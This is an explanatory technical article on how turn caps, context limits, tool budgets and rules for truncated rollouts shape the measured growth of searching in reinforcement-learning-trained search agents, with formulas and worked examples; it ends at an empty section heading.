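# How turn caps, context limits and tool budgets affect the measured growth of searching in trained research agents

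## How search agents are trained and which limits apply to them

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly calling a search engine and often a page reader. Researchers now train many such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a large number of questions, a program or a second model marks the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Papers on these agents often include a curve of the average number of searches per question, which often rises during training. The rise may mean that the model has learned to look further before it answers, but it can happen only within the limits that designers set in advance on how many steps an attempt may take and how much text it may hold.

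### One attempt at a question

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) described a simple design that many later systems follow. A prompt tells the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers, a search query between a second pair if it lacks some knowledge, and its final answer between a third. When the model finishes a query, the program running it pauses it, sends the query to the search engine and adds the results to the text. The model then continues from there. Each cycle of writing, calling a tool and receiving the result is a turn, and the complete attempt from question to answer is a rollout.

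In one rollout from Jin and colleagues, the model is asked for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born. It reasons that it must first identify the singer, searches for the fragrance, and finds Britney Spears. It then searches for her birthplace and finds McComb, Mississippi, which already answers the question. It still runs a third search, for the location of McComb, before answering. Jin and colleagues interpret this extra search as self-verification. A comparison model trained without a search engine guesses that the singer is Beyoncé and the city is Houston.

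The prompt in this system allows the model to "search as many times as you want", but the program stops after four actions by default, and the answer counts as one of them. A malformed action also counts, and the program then inserts a request to rethink. The longest successful rollout under the default setting is therefore three searches and an answer. The fragrance rollout may have ended because the model had enough evidence, but the model also had no actions left.

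### Demonstrations, rewards and comparisons

Many designers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, attempt 15,000 questions. They kept the 6,300 attempts that followed the required format and reached the right answer, and trained two small models on them. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 1,505 demonstrations and accepted only those with 4 to 18 research turns. Such a filter sets a range of search lengths before reinforcement learning begins, so the designers have helped choose the level from which searching later rises or falls.

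The order of the stages varies. Jin and colleagues started with reinforcement learning, without demonstrations of searching. *Iris* (2026) alternates the two methods, using good attempts from one round of reinforcement learning as demonstrations for the next.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, not worked examples. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Jin and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference string and 0 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues train agents to write long reports, which have no single correct version, so a language model grades each report against a list of requirements. Their reward also includes a term, weighted at 5 percent, that rises with the number of calls up to a ceiling, so it is not a pure outcome reward. The full method also credits individual turns for finding new evidence. Its rollouts still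 shortened from 13.2 turns early in training to 7.8 near the end, so training does not always increase searching.

To turn rewards into changes in the model, most of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. (Jin and colleagues used an older method, PPO, by default and compared it with GRPO.) The model produces a group of *K* rollouts for the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. In the notation of Coelho and colleagues, rollout *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* receives the advantage

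$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where μ is the mean reward of the group, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Take four rollouts of which one is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation 0.5, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.5 and each of the others −0.5.

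Every token the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. Masking keeps text from the search engine out of the calculation. When Jin and colleagues removed masking, the average score of their 7-billion-parameter model on seven question sets fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

The formula does not include the number of searches. With a pure outcome reward, the comparison favours more searching only when the rollouts that searched more within a group also tend to be correct. If the correct rollout in the example searched five times and the three failures searched twice each, the update makes all five searches more likely, including any that contributed nothing. With a cap of three searches, this comparison could not have occurred because no rollout could have searched five times.

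If all rollouts in a group are correct or all are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Coelho and colleagues give the probability of this as *p<sup>K</sup>* + (1 − *p*)*<sup>K</sup>*, where *p* is the model's chance of answering the question correctly in one attempt and *K* is the number of rollouts. With four rollouts and a 10 percent chance of success, about 66 percent of groups yield no signal. A question that needs more searching than the limits allow will mostly produce groups in which every rollout is wrong, barring lucky guesses.

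### What each limit stops

A **turn cap** is the maximum number of turns in one run. It stops the agent regardless of its progress. *Harness-Search* (2026) distinguishes a cap on total turns, which its experiments vary from 10 to 80, from a cap on consecutive searches, after which the agent must consolidate what it has found. Some designers instead use the reward to discourage long runs. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), the agent may continue past a set number of rounds, but a penalty grows with each additional round, and repeated queries also incur a small penalty.

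A **tool budget** is the maximum number of tool calls allowed in one run. If an agent makes exactly one call per turn, this is the same as a turn cap. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines it that way and does not count the final answer. The two limits differ when an agent can make several calls in one turn.

The **context window** is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take in at once. It holds the question, the model's reasoning and every search result. When it is full, the run cannot continue as it is, even if many turns remain, which is why *Iris* describes the effective search budget as much smaller than the nominal window. Context management relaxes this limit by dropping, shortening or summarising earlier text. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), a model trained with restricted access to old tool output made substantially more tool calls than one trained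 without this restriction, while its active context stayed much shorter.

The **response length** limit caps how much the model may write in a single turn. Jin and colleagues set it at 500 tokens, and Zhu and colleagues at 8,192. It restricts long reasoning and doesn't directly limit searching, although the model may be cut off before it writes its query.

**Limits on tool-result length** cut what a search engine or page reader returns. They can raise or lower the number of searches, since shorter results leave room for more calls but may omit the fact the agent needed. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, sets an extremely generous limit. Its evaluation cuts web pages at 95,000 tokens in a 128,000-token context window, so one very long page can fill about three quarters of the window.

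A **wall-clock timeout** ends a run after a fixed time, so a slow search engine can reduce the number of searches even if the model hasn't changed. This limit is easy to overlook because papers usually state their limits in turns and tokens. *Harness-Search*, for example, reports how long runs take, including the slowest 1 percent, but both budgets it varies are counts of actions.

These limits interact. Jin and colleagues allow 500 written tokens and 500 retrieved tokens per round, so four full rounds take up 4,000 tokens of a 4,096-token sequence limit. Doubling the action budget alone would make little difference to rollouts that use their full allowance in each round. Zhu and colleagues allow 20 turns, but eight search results at the maximum length of 4,096 tokens would fill their 32,768-token window.

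Which limit ends a run depends heavily on what the tools add to the context. Yen and colleagues classified the causes of failed runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Failed runs with ReAct, a framework that in their version adds the full text of all search results to the context, mostly ran out of context window. Search-o1 summarises the results first, and its failed runs almost all exhausted the tool budget. A third framework, from Hugging Face, often ended runs early without reaching a limit. A limit is binding when it stops a substantial share of runs before the model would have stopped by itself. The same cap can be binding in one framework and irrelevant in another.

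These limits differ widely between systems. *SearchArt* (2026), a recent recipe for training on long searches, sets much higher limits than the early work did.

| System | Cap on one run | Context or sequence limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 4 actions, answer included | 4,096 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20 turns, answer included | 32,768 |
| *SearchArt* | 100 tool-call turns | 128,000 |
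| *Rufus-Air* (evaluation) | 200 tool calls | 128,000 |

### Queries, calls and turns

The middle column of the table mixes actions, turns and calls, and reported search counts mix units in the same way. The agent of Zhu and colleagues has 20 turns including the answer, which leaves at most 19 for research. It makes one call per research turn, but a search call may contain two queries, so it can make up to 19 calls containing 38 queries. Coelho and colleagues let their agent issue up to three parallel queries per turn, which would allow 57 queries in 19 turns.

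The number of queries per turn can also vary with the type of question. Coelho and colleagues found that their agent used fewer turns but more queries per turn on comparative questions, such as which of four rulers was youngest at accession, than on other questions. Counting turns would therefore show less searching on comparative questions, but counting queries might not.

Page reading also affects call counts. Yen and colleagues count both searches and page retrievals as tool calls. Search-o1 automatically fetches the pages behind its search results, so with GLM-4.7 Flash as the model, it averaged 155 calls on BrowseComp under a tool budget of 50. Yen and colleagues' own framework, SLIM, lets the model choose which pages to open, and it averaged 52 calls under a budget of 150. Comparing call counts alone would make Search-o1 seem a much more persistent searcher than SLIM, even though it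 had the smaller budget.

Other conventions are narrower. *Rufus-Air* counts turns that contain at least one tool call, which merges parallel calls into one. In *Harness-Search*, turns spent consolidating evidence count toward the same total as searches. *TRACE* (2026) has the clearest counts of these systems, with one browser call per turn and separate records of repeated queries and reopened documents. Counting conventions alone can therefore produce twofold or threefold differences between papers, so a trend within one paper is safer evidence than a comparison of levels across several.

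### Learned searching or more room

Reported growth in searching can occur because training changed how long the model keeps searching or because designers allowed it more searches. If the limits stay the same, they still determine how high the count can go, but the growth cannot come from a larger allowance. Even then, growth does not always mean the model has become more persistent. Jin and colleagues plot the number of *valid* searches, which rises during training, but this number would also rise if the model merely stopped garbling its queries. When designers raise the cap or add context management between training stages, either the training or the looser limits could explain the growth. The learned part is a change in when the model itself stops searching, and it can be seen only when the limits are held constant.

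An outcome reward scores only the final answer, not the searches that lead to it. If the growth in searching is learned, then rewarding only final answers is enough to teach an agent to keep gathering information while its evidence is thin, and some of that habit should persist when the cap changes. If the growth comes mostly from limits that leave more room to search, the curve reflects the designers' settings, and designers who want persistent agents may have to reward the intermediate steps directly.

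Coelho and colleagues report other researchers' objection that agents trained on outcomes alone drift towards repetitive queries, because the reward doesn't favour varied queries or fewer searches. If they are right, even learned growth may partly consist of searches that add no information. The third search in the fragrance example could be a sensible check or a wasted call, and the rollout's reward is 1 either way.

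## How a limit changes the number of searches that is measured

Suppose a model would end a run by itself after *L* turns, and the designers set a turn cap of *C*. The log of the run then shows

$$N = \min(L, C)$$

turns. Under a cap of 10, a run that would have ended after 7 turns counts as 7, and a run that would have lasted 60 counts as 10. Statisticians call the second kind of record censored, because it gives only a lower bound on the true value. Training curves plot the average of *N*, but a claim that the model has learned to search longer is a claim about *L*.

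### The recorded average

The gap between the two averages depends on how *L* varies from run to run. The simplest assumption is that the model has the same chance *p* of stopping after every turn, whatever it has found so far. Its natural mean, the average number of turns without any cap, is then 1/*p*. All runs take a first turn, a fraction 1 − *p* take a second, a fraction (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> take a third, and so on until turn *C*. Adding these fractions gives the recorded mean:

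$$E[\min(L, C)] = 1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{C-1} = \frac{1 - (1-p)^C}{p}$$

The table applies this formula to two imaginary models, with numbers chosen for illustration. The percentages are the share of runs that the cap cuts off before the model would have stopped on its own.

| Turn cap | Recorded mean, natural mean 10 | Recorded mean, natural mean 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 (66% cut off) | 3.9 (92%) |
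| 10 | 6.5 (35%) | 9.1 (82%) |
| 50 | 9.9 (1%) | 31.8 (36%) |
| 128 | 10.0 (under 0.1%) | 46.2 (8%) |

A turn cap can hide the effect of training, and a change in the cap can be mistaken for that effect. If training raises the natural mean from 10 turns to 50, the recorded average rises only from 3.4 to 3.9 under a cap of 4, but from 10 to 46 under a cap of 128. If a model's natural mean is already 50 and training doesn't change it, raising the cap from 10 to 128 still raises the recorded average from 9.1 to 46.

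The fraction (1 − *p*)<sup>*C*</sup> in the formula is also the share of runs that the cap cuts off, so the recorded mean equals the natural mean multiplied by the share of runs that ended on their own. In the first cell of the table, 34 percent of runs ended on their own, and dividing 3.4 by 0.34 gives the natural mean of 10. If a paper reports this share next to the average, readers can roughly estimate how long the model would have gone on without the cap.

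The estimate assumes that the chance of stopping stays the same after turn *C*, but runs under that cap provide no evidence about later turns. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They often use the restricted mean survival time, which *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* defines as the mean of min(*T*, *t*\*), where *T* is the survival time and *t*\* is a chosen horizon. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that horizon, just as the sum above adds up the fractions of runs still going. According to *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting*, researchers can estimate the full mean without extrapolating only if the survival curve reaches zero during the observation period. For a search agent, this means every run must end on its own before reaching a limit.

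A cap can reverse the direction of a measured change. The clinical-trials paper points out that the difference in restricted means between two groups could change sign if their survival curves cross. Suppose an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) always takes 6 turns, while a later one takes 2 turns on half of the questions and 30 on the other half. The later checkpoint searches far more overall, with an average of 16 turns, but a cap of 8 would reduce its recorded average to 5, and the curve would show a decline.

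If a paper averages only the runs that ended on their own, most of the measured growth disappears, even under a less severe cap. Counted this way with a cap of 10, the hypothetical models in the table would average 4.6 and 5.3 turns, although one would search five times as long as the other without a cap.

### How many turns fit in a context window

A token limit implies a turn limit. If the model writes *a* tokens per turn, the tools return *r* tokens per turn and the window holds *W* tokens, then about *W*/(*a* + *r*) turns fit. For example, if the model writes 300 tokens per turn and the tools return 2,100, each turn uses 2,400 tokens, so a window of 32,000 holds about 13 turns, before allowing for the question and the instructions.

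Now suppose that the program keeps everything the model has written but only the last *K* tool results. The number of turns that fit becomes

$$N = \frac{W - Kr}{a}$$

With five results kept, the results occupy 10,500 tokens, and the remaining 21,500 have room for about 71 turns of the model's own writing. That is more than five times the ceiling without the rule, for the same model and window. *Beyond Turn Limits* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports values of the same order for 32,000-token windows: 10 to 15 turns without such a rule and nearly 100 with one. Doubling the window to 64,000 tokens raises the ceiling from 13 turns to 26 without the rule. With the rule, the ceiling rises from 71 to 178, because all of the added space goes to the model's own short messages.

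The division assumes that every turn adds about the same amount of text. *ContextPilot* (2026), a paper on teaching agents to manage their own context, provides some support. It tracks the input length of WebExplorer-8B, a search agent with 8 billion parameters, in BrowseComp runs of at least 15 turns, and finds that it grows almost linearly to around 30,000 tokens. That sample leaves out shorter runs, including any that ended early because a few long pages filled the context window.

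When a system has both a turn cap and a context window, the average number of turns doesn't show which of them ended the runs. Zhu and colleagues allow 20 turns, but these fit in the context window only if they average less than about 1,640 tokens each, including the final report. A single call that reads two pages can return 4,096 tokens. At 2,500 tokens per turn, the window would be full after 13 turns, so it could have ended runs even early on, when their agent averaged 13.2 turns, well below the cap of 20.

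A rule for managing context can also change *L*, which the formula min(*L*, *C*) treats as a fixed property of the model. Yen and colleagues ran the same model, o4-mini, on BrowseComp questions with a tool budget of 100 and varied how often the program summarised the history. The agent made about 54 calls per question when the program summarised every 50 turns, about 35 when it summarised every 25 turns, and about 33 when it summarised each time the context reached 32,000 tokens. More frequent summaries left more free space in the window, so the agent must have searched less because the rule affected when it chose to stop.

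When an agent manages its context by calling tools, the number of tool calls is a poor measure of searching. In *ContextPilot*'s training on long documents, retrieval made up roughly half of all tool calls at first. Its share then fell, while the shares of planning, memory and offloading calls (which move text out of the context) rose. In a system like this, the total number of tool calls could grow even if the number of searches did not.

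### Averages well below the cap

A cap can lower the mean number of turns even when the recorded mean is well below the cap, because a few long runs may account for much of the mean without the cap. Suppose that 90 percent of runs stop after 3 turns and the other 10 percent would last 60. The mean without a cap is 8.7 turns, but under a cap of 10 the recorded mean is 3.7. If training then doubles the share of long runs to 20 percent, the mean without a cap rises to 14.4, while the recorded mean rises only to 4.4.

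The long runs may also be worth having. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) groups runs on four sets of research questions by their number of tool calls. Runs with fewer calls generally succeed more often, presumably in part because easy questions need less searching. Runs with more than 40 calls still succeed 17.5 percent of the time on average. A cap of 40 calls would cut off all of these runs, including the successful ones, and under GRPO those successes would make long searches more likely on hard questions.

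A low average can also result from the cap, if the model adapted to it during training. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with four different methods. Under their default cap of 4 tool-call turns, the agents averaged between 1.6 and 3.0 turns. When they trained under a cap of 32, the agents from two of the methods averaged about 8 turns and those from the other two averaged about 4.

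The agent trained with the simplest of the four methods, which rewards only the final answer, averaged 1.7 turns under the cap of 4. If the chance of stopping is constant, the capped-count formula implies that the cap cut off fewer than 4 percent of runs and that the mean without it would be about 1.8. Raising the cap for the finished agent should therefore have barely changed its count. But the agent trained with the same method under the higher cap averaged about 8 turns. The constant chance is a crude assumption, though it would have to be very wrong for cut-off runs to explain a gap of that size. Most of the difference probably came from what the model learned under each cap.

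Zhao and colleagues' accuracy results fit this reading. Giving an agent more turns after training than it had during training never improved its score by more than 0.3 points. An agent that has learned to stop after two searches would not use thirty more turns. The evidence is indirect, however, because accuracy would also barely change if the agent used the extra turns and found nothing helpful.

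Designers can also build the cap into the reward. *SearchArt* gives its agent an efficiency reward based on the number of turns divided by the maximum allowed. The reward rises as a run approaches a minimum useful length, then stays flat over a range of acceptable lengths. If that range began at 20 percent of the maximum (an invented figure), the agent would need 10 turns to reach it under a cap of 50 and 20 turns under a cap of 100. Raising the cap would then teach the agent to search longer even if no run came near the cap.

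An agent's usual number of calls can be far below the limit reported as "up to *N* calls". Yen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, the same budget of 150 tool calls on several benchmarks in their own framework. It averaged 70.5 calls on BrowseComp, 23.5 on GAIA (a set of tasks for general assistants), and 2.2 on difficult health questions from HealthBench.

The number after "up to" is sometimes the longest run that researchers observed, which depends on how many runs they examined. If an agent has a constant chance of stopping after each turn and would average 10 turns without a limit, the longest of 1,000 runs would be expected to last about 70 turns. The high maxima associated with ASearcher and MiroThinker, two search agents trained with very generous limits, should be interpreted cautiously for the same reason.

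### Limits that rise during training

Many designers raise the limits while the model is learning. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) describes preliminary experiments in which agents that started with a large number of turns fell into redundant reasoning and unproductive actions, and training eventually collapsed. A permanently small cap narrowed the agents' exploration, so the method starts with a low cap and raises it in phases. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that also handle images, follows the same approach and expands the budget to 75 turns. It also starts low because the late turns of long rollouts early in training use computing power but contribute little to the final reward.

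These schedules make the growth in searching hard to interpret. *WebExplorer* (2025), the paper behind the 8-billion-parameter agent mentioned above, raises the limit from 50 turns and 64,000 tokens to 75 turns and 96,000 tokens, then to 100 turns and 128,000 tokens, and plots the average number of tool calls over training as one curve. By the formula, a model whose natural mean stayed at 50 turns would average 32, 39 and 43 turns under those three caps, while one whose natural mean stayed at 10 would average about 10 under all of them. The schedule could therefore explain much of a rise in tool calls or none of it, depending on how close the model's runs were to the cap when training began.

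Higher limits may increase searching, but designers may also raise limits because the agent is already searching more. *WebExplorer* describes its higher limits as a response to a model that was producing more complex runs. *Long-MDR* likewise cites greater tool use in later intervals as a reason for increasing the budget as the agent improves. But the later intervals also have larger budgets, so one would expect greater tool use in them even if the designers had raised the budget for no reason.

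The timing of the growth can help distinguish the effect of the cap from learning. If a model was already hitting the cap, its turn count should jump when the cap rises and then stay level, whereas learned growth should build up between changes. Readers can check this only if the paper marks the changes on the curve, and some schedules have no distinct changes to mark. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on adjusting the turn cap during training, includes one schedule that raises the cap by 0.2 turns at every training step and another that raises it from 15 turns to 20, 30 and 50 at intervals of 50 steps. Under the stepped schedule, the unchanging model with a natural mean of 50 turns would average 13, 17, 23 and 32 turns, which would look like steady learning on a smoothed plot. The paper also includes agents trained under fixed caps of 15 and 50 turns, which provide a baseline.

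### Two checkpoints under two limits

Researchers can separate the two causes without any further training. They take an earlier and a later checkpoint from the same run, and test each one under a low limit and a high limit, with the same questions and tools. If the natural mean really did rise from 10 turns to 50, the formula gives these four averages:

| | Cap of 10 | Cap of 128 |
|---|---|---|
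| Earlier checkpoint | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Later checkpoint | 9.1 | 46.2 |

If training had changed nothing and the natural mean had been 50 throughout, both rows would contain 9.1 and 46.2. The two explanations imply the same results for the later checkpoint but different results for the earlier one. The most informative test is therefore to run the earlier checkpoint with the high limit, though this isn't necessary for the purposes of a paper that raises the limit during training.

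The learned disposition is easiest to see in the right-hand column, where few runs reach the cap. Dividing the whole rise, from 6.5 to 46.2 turns, between training and the higher cap is harder. Counting the cap first attributes 3.5 turns to the cap and 36.2 to training, while counting training first attributes 2.6 turns to training and 37.1 to the cap. Both calculations are correct, so it is more useful to report all four numbers than to make a statement such as "most of the growth came from the higher limit", which can depend entirely on which is counted first.

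The test requires every limit to be high, because raising the turn cap to 128 achieves little if the context window fills after 13 turns. The context management must also stay the same, given how much the summarising rule changed o4-mini's behaviour. A model that never saw a long run in training may behave erratically in one, so a short run under the high limit could result from that or from a settled habit of stopping.

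Existing papers contain parts of this comparison. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains agents to explore more thoroughly with tools, tests checkpoints after 20, 40, 60 and 80 steps of reinforcement learning and records the average number of tool calls at each. Tool use rises for every method it compares. Agents that began with shallow searching remain comparatively shallow at the end, so both the starting point and the training matter. Zhao and colleagues instead test finished agents under several evaluation budgets. Testing each checkpoint under several budgets would combine the two designs and take only a few more evaluation runs.

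The comparison shows how the two checkpoints behave, but not how the later one would have behaved if the designers had trained it under another cap. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained with a cap of 4 turns might have searched little under any limit, and only retraining showed that the same method could produce longer searches.

### What a paper should report

Few papers run all four tests, but most could report enough from their existing logs for readers to judge the role of the limits. The distribution of run lengths would be the most useful addition. An average of 3.7 turns could come from runs that all stop after 3 or 4, or from the mixture described earlier, in which a tenth of runs are cut off at 10. A histogram would distinguish these cases, because the runs that were cut off would form a spike at 10 turns.

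*PrimeSeeker* (2026) plots the number of tool calls per run for several collections of recorded search runs. In one collection, DeepResearch-9K, most runs make few tool calls, but a small cluster falls near the maximum. *PrimeSeeker* suggests that this cluster may reflect runs reaching the limit of a tool budget. The collection's average would not have revealed the cluster. The plots are smoothed, which spreads out a spike at the cap, so raw counts would be better for detecting one.

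The distribution should also come from the runs being studied. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for agents, plots turns, messages and tool calls separately. It notes that its figures describe reinforcement learning rollouts, not the selected demonstrations, whose lengths may differ.

Papers should report the share of runs that hit each limit, including the turn cap and the context window. The necessary information is usually in the logs. The program in *TRACE*, for instance, stops a rollout when the model gives a final answer, reaches the limit on tool turns, or hits a context or generation limit. With these shares, readers can tell whether a limit was binding and make the rough correction for the natural mean.

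Researchers need to record why each run stopped separately from whether its answer was correct. Yen and colleagues sorted runs by how they ended but put all correct runs into one category. An agent that used up its budget and then answered correctly would count as correct, so the categories give only the share of failed runs that hit a limit. The reason for stopping should come from the log, because the final output may not show it. When an agent in Zhu and colleagues' system reaches a limit without a valid report, the program ends its tool use and has the model write one from what it has collected. A reader could not tell from the finished report that the search had been cut short.

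A paper should list every change of limit during training, with the step at which it happened, and mark each change on the curve of search counts. The list should include changes to the context window, the length of tool results and the rule for dropping or summarising old text, because any of these can change the count as much as a new turn cap does. A reader who sees only "maximum 100 turns" in a table of settings will assume that the cap was 100 from the beginning.

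## What training does with runs that hit the limit

When a limit ends a run before the model has answered, the training program can score the run zero, leave it out of the update, drop it from the comparison altogether, or make the model answer from what it has gathered. Each rule teaches the model something different about long searches, so a limit can change when the model chooses to stop, even in runs that end well before reaching it.

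### One group under four rules

Suppose GRPO compares eight rollouts for one question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Three rollouts end in a correct answer, three end in a wrong answer, and two hit the turn cap before producing an answer. The table shows the resulting advantages.

| Rule for the cut-off runs | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them zero | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
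| Count them in the average but leave them out of the update | +1.29 | −0.77 | none |
| Drop them from the group | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |
| Force an answer (one of the two is correct) | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 and −1.00 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, as *LexiHorizon* does. The sample standard deviation, which the earlier example of four rollouts used, would give −0.72 instead of −0.77.

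If the cut-off runs score zero, the group has three rewards of 1 and five of 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so each cut-off run gets an advantage of −0.77. The update makes everything the model wrote in those runs less likely, including queries that found useful evidence. Runs that hit a turn cap are the longest in their group, so the update trains the model away from long searches.

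Leaving the cut-off runs out of the update removes that direct push, but an indirect one remains because their zeros still lower the group average. The advantages of the six finished runs add up to +1.55 rather than zero, so on balance the update favours runs that finish.

If the program drops the cut-off runs before it computes the average, half of the remaining six are correct and the advantages are +1 and −1. The update then contains no information about the cut-off runs. Dropping them matters more on hard questions. Suppose one run answers correctly and the cap stops the other seven. The correct run gets an advantage of 2.65 if the other seven count as zeros in the average, but if the program drops them, there is nothing to compare the correct run with and the group provides no signal.

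Forcing an answer at the limit can lead training to reward a long search. If one of the two runs that hit the limit answers correctly, that run gets +1, and the update makes its searches more likely. If both are wrong, each gets −0.77, as if it had scored zero. Training under this rule does little to teach the model to stop by itself, since the program will collect an answer anyway.

The strength of these pushes also depends on how the algorithm averages over tokens. The original GRPO averages within each rollout first, so a run of 30 turns has the same total weight as a run of 5. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO for mathematical reasoning, averages over all tokens in the group. If the finished runs in the example lasted 5 turns and the cut-off runs 30, the two cut-off runs would contain about two thirds of the tokens. *VL Norm* (2025), a paper on averaging over responses of different lengths,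 found that responses over the limit similarly tended to dominate the update on arithmetic puzzles.

### Pressure to answer before the limit

*Cliff* (2026), a paper on training models from the first mistake in a solution, treats zero scores for over-length rollouts as a general feature of GRPO. It notes that these rollouts almost always get a zero reward and a negative advantage, which holds back growth in length.

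Some designers push agents harder to answer before the limit. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) gives a reward of −1 to runs that exceed the turn limit without submitting an answer, so that the agent learns when it has enough information instead of searching indefinitely. In the example group, that penalty would lower the cut-off runs to −1.44 and raise the wrong answers to −0.16. An unsure agent would then do much better to guess than to risk another search.

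Partial credit can have a similar effect without any explicit penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained agents under a cap of 8,192 generated tokens and compared two main rewards. Exact match gives credit only for the right answer, while F1 also gives some credit for an answer that shares words with the right one. In a run over the full training set, the F1 agent went from 6.6 tool calls to 3.4, while the exact-match agent ended at 6.2, close to where it began.

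The paper's hypothesis is that the token cap acts as a hidden length penalty. A run that reaches the cap scores zero because it never completes its answer. Under exact match, a finished but wrong answer also scores zero, so finishing helps only if the answer is right. Under F1, almost any finished answer may earn some credit. If each wrong answer in the example group earned 0.2, its advantage would be −0.58, compared with −1.04 for a cut-off run.

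The share of cut-off runs supports this explanation. With F1 rewards, it fell to about 1 percent in every training run, but with exact match it ended at 10, 14 and 36 percent in three training runs with different random seeds. But the experiment changed the reward and kept the rule for cut-off runs the same. Partial credit also gives the model more feedback on every question, and that alone could have taught it to search more efficiently.

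If the hypothesis is right, a limit can affect the search count during training even if agents rarely reach it by the end. The F1 agents almost never reached the cap at the end of training, so a reader who checked only then would conclude that it had no effect. The same process may explain why the agent that Zhao and colleagues trained under a cap of four turns averaged 1.7, if its cut-off runs scored zero. Papers should therefore report the share of cut-off runs throughout training, not just for the finished agent.

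### Leaving long runs out of the update

Two common alternatives to a flat penalty come from *DAPO*. Its experiments involve competition mathematics and no searching, but there too, sound reasoning may receive a bad score only because it was long. One alternative, overlong filtering, masks the loss of truncated responses so they don't contribute to the update. Adding it to plain GRPO raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36.

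The other alternative is a penalty that grows gradually as a response approaches the limit. With the paper's settings, a response of |*y*| tokens receives

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le 16{,}384\\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096}, & 16{,}384<|y|\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1, & |y|>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

The program adds this penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range, earns 0.5. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* applies the same idea to turns by penalizing additional search rounds.

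*VSearcher* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of filtering to train an agent that answers questions about images by searching the web. Each run can use up to 30 tool calls, a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, 28,000 further tokens and two and a half hours. Runs that exceed any of these limits or fail through unexpected errors are used to compute advantages but are left out of the loss, as in the second row of the table. This seems sensible for a timeout or a crashed tool, since neither is much evidence of whether the model searched well.

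The token limit may stop many of these runs before the call limit does. Thirty calls fit into 28,000 tokens only if each turn, including the tool's response, averages at most about 930 tokens. Page visits per question rose steadily during training, while image searches stayed around 0.6. The filtering rule could have helped visits grow by removing the direct penalty for running out of tokens, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train a second agent under a different rule for comparison.

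Filtering out truncated runs can also make truncation much more common. *EasyPPO* (2026) studies PPO, an older method that uses a second model, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. When the experimenters removed truncated runs from the training of both models, the reward among finished runs rose, but the share of truncated runs approached 100 percent. Training then optimised the reward given that a run finishes, so a model that finished only one run in a hundred would score perfectly if it always answered that one correctly. Keeping truncated runs in the critic's training restored some pressure to finish, although training was still not fully stable.

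### Evidence from mathematics and code

Several experiments on reasoning models change the rule for truncated responses and measure the effect on length. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares the rules in the first three rows of the table on mathematics problems. Response length fell when truncated responses received their ordinary negative advantages. Both forms of masking slowed that fall, and the share of truncated responses rose when the program removed them before computing the group average. In that case, accuracy among finished responses kept improving while overall training accuracy declined, much as in the PPO experiment.

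*VL Norm* compares DAPO's two alternatives, filtering and the gradual penalty, on the arithmetic puzzles, using a model with 3 billion parameters. Filtering produced the longest responses and the gradual penalty the shortest, but neither improved the results here. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trains coding models, varies the share of eligible truncated responses that the program masks. Masking more of them made responses lengthen faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking only 30 percent had nearly the same effect on growth as masking all of them.

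Whether the additional length is useful seems to depend on the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that filtering improved performance when the limit was 8,000 tokens but hurt it at 32,000, where the model trained without filtering also wrote more concisely. This is possibly because a tight limit cuts off many good solutions, while a generous one mostly cuts off failed ones. Consistent with this, *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that many responses cut off at 20,000 tokens were repeating themselves or failing to stop.

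The effect probably runs in the same direction for search agents. If training doesn't penalize long runs, it puts less pressure on the model to keep them short, so growth in searching could partly come from the filtering rule. The size of the effect is much less certain, because a reasoning model fills the limit with its own text, whereas tool results take up much of a search agent's context. A search agent could also respond to a penalty by writing less between searches without searching less.

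### What happens in search agents

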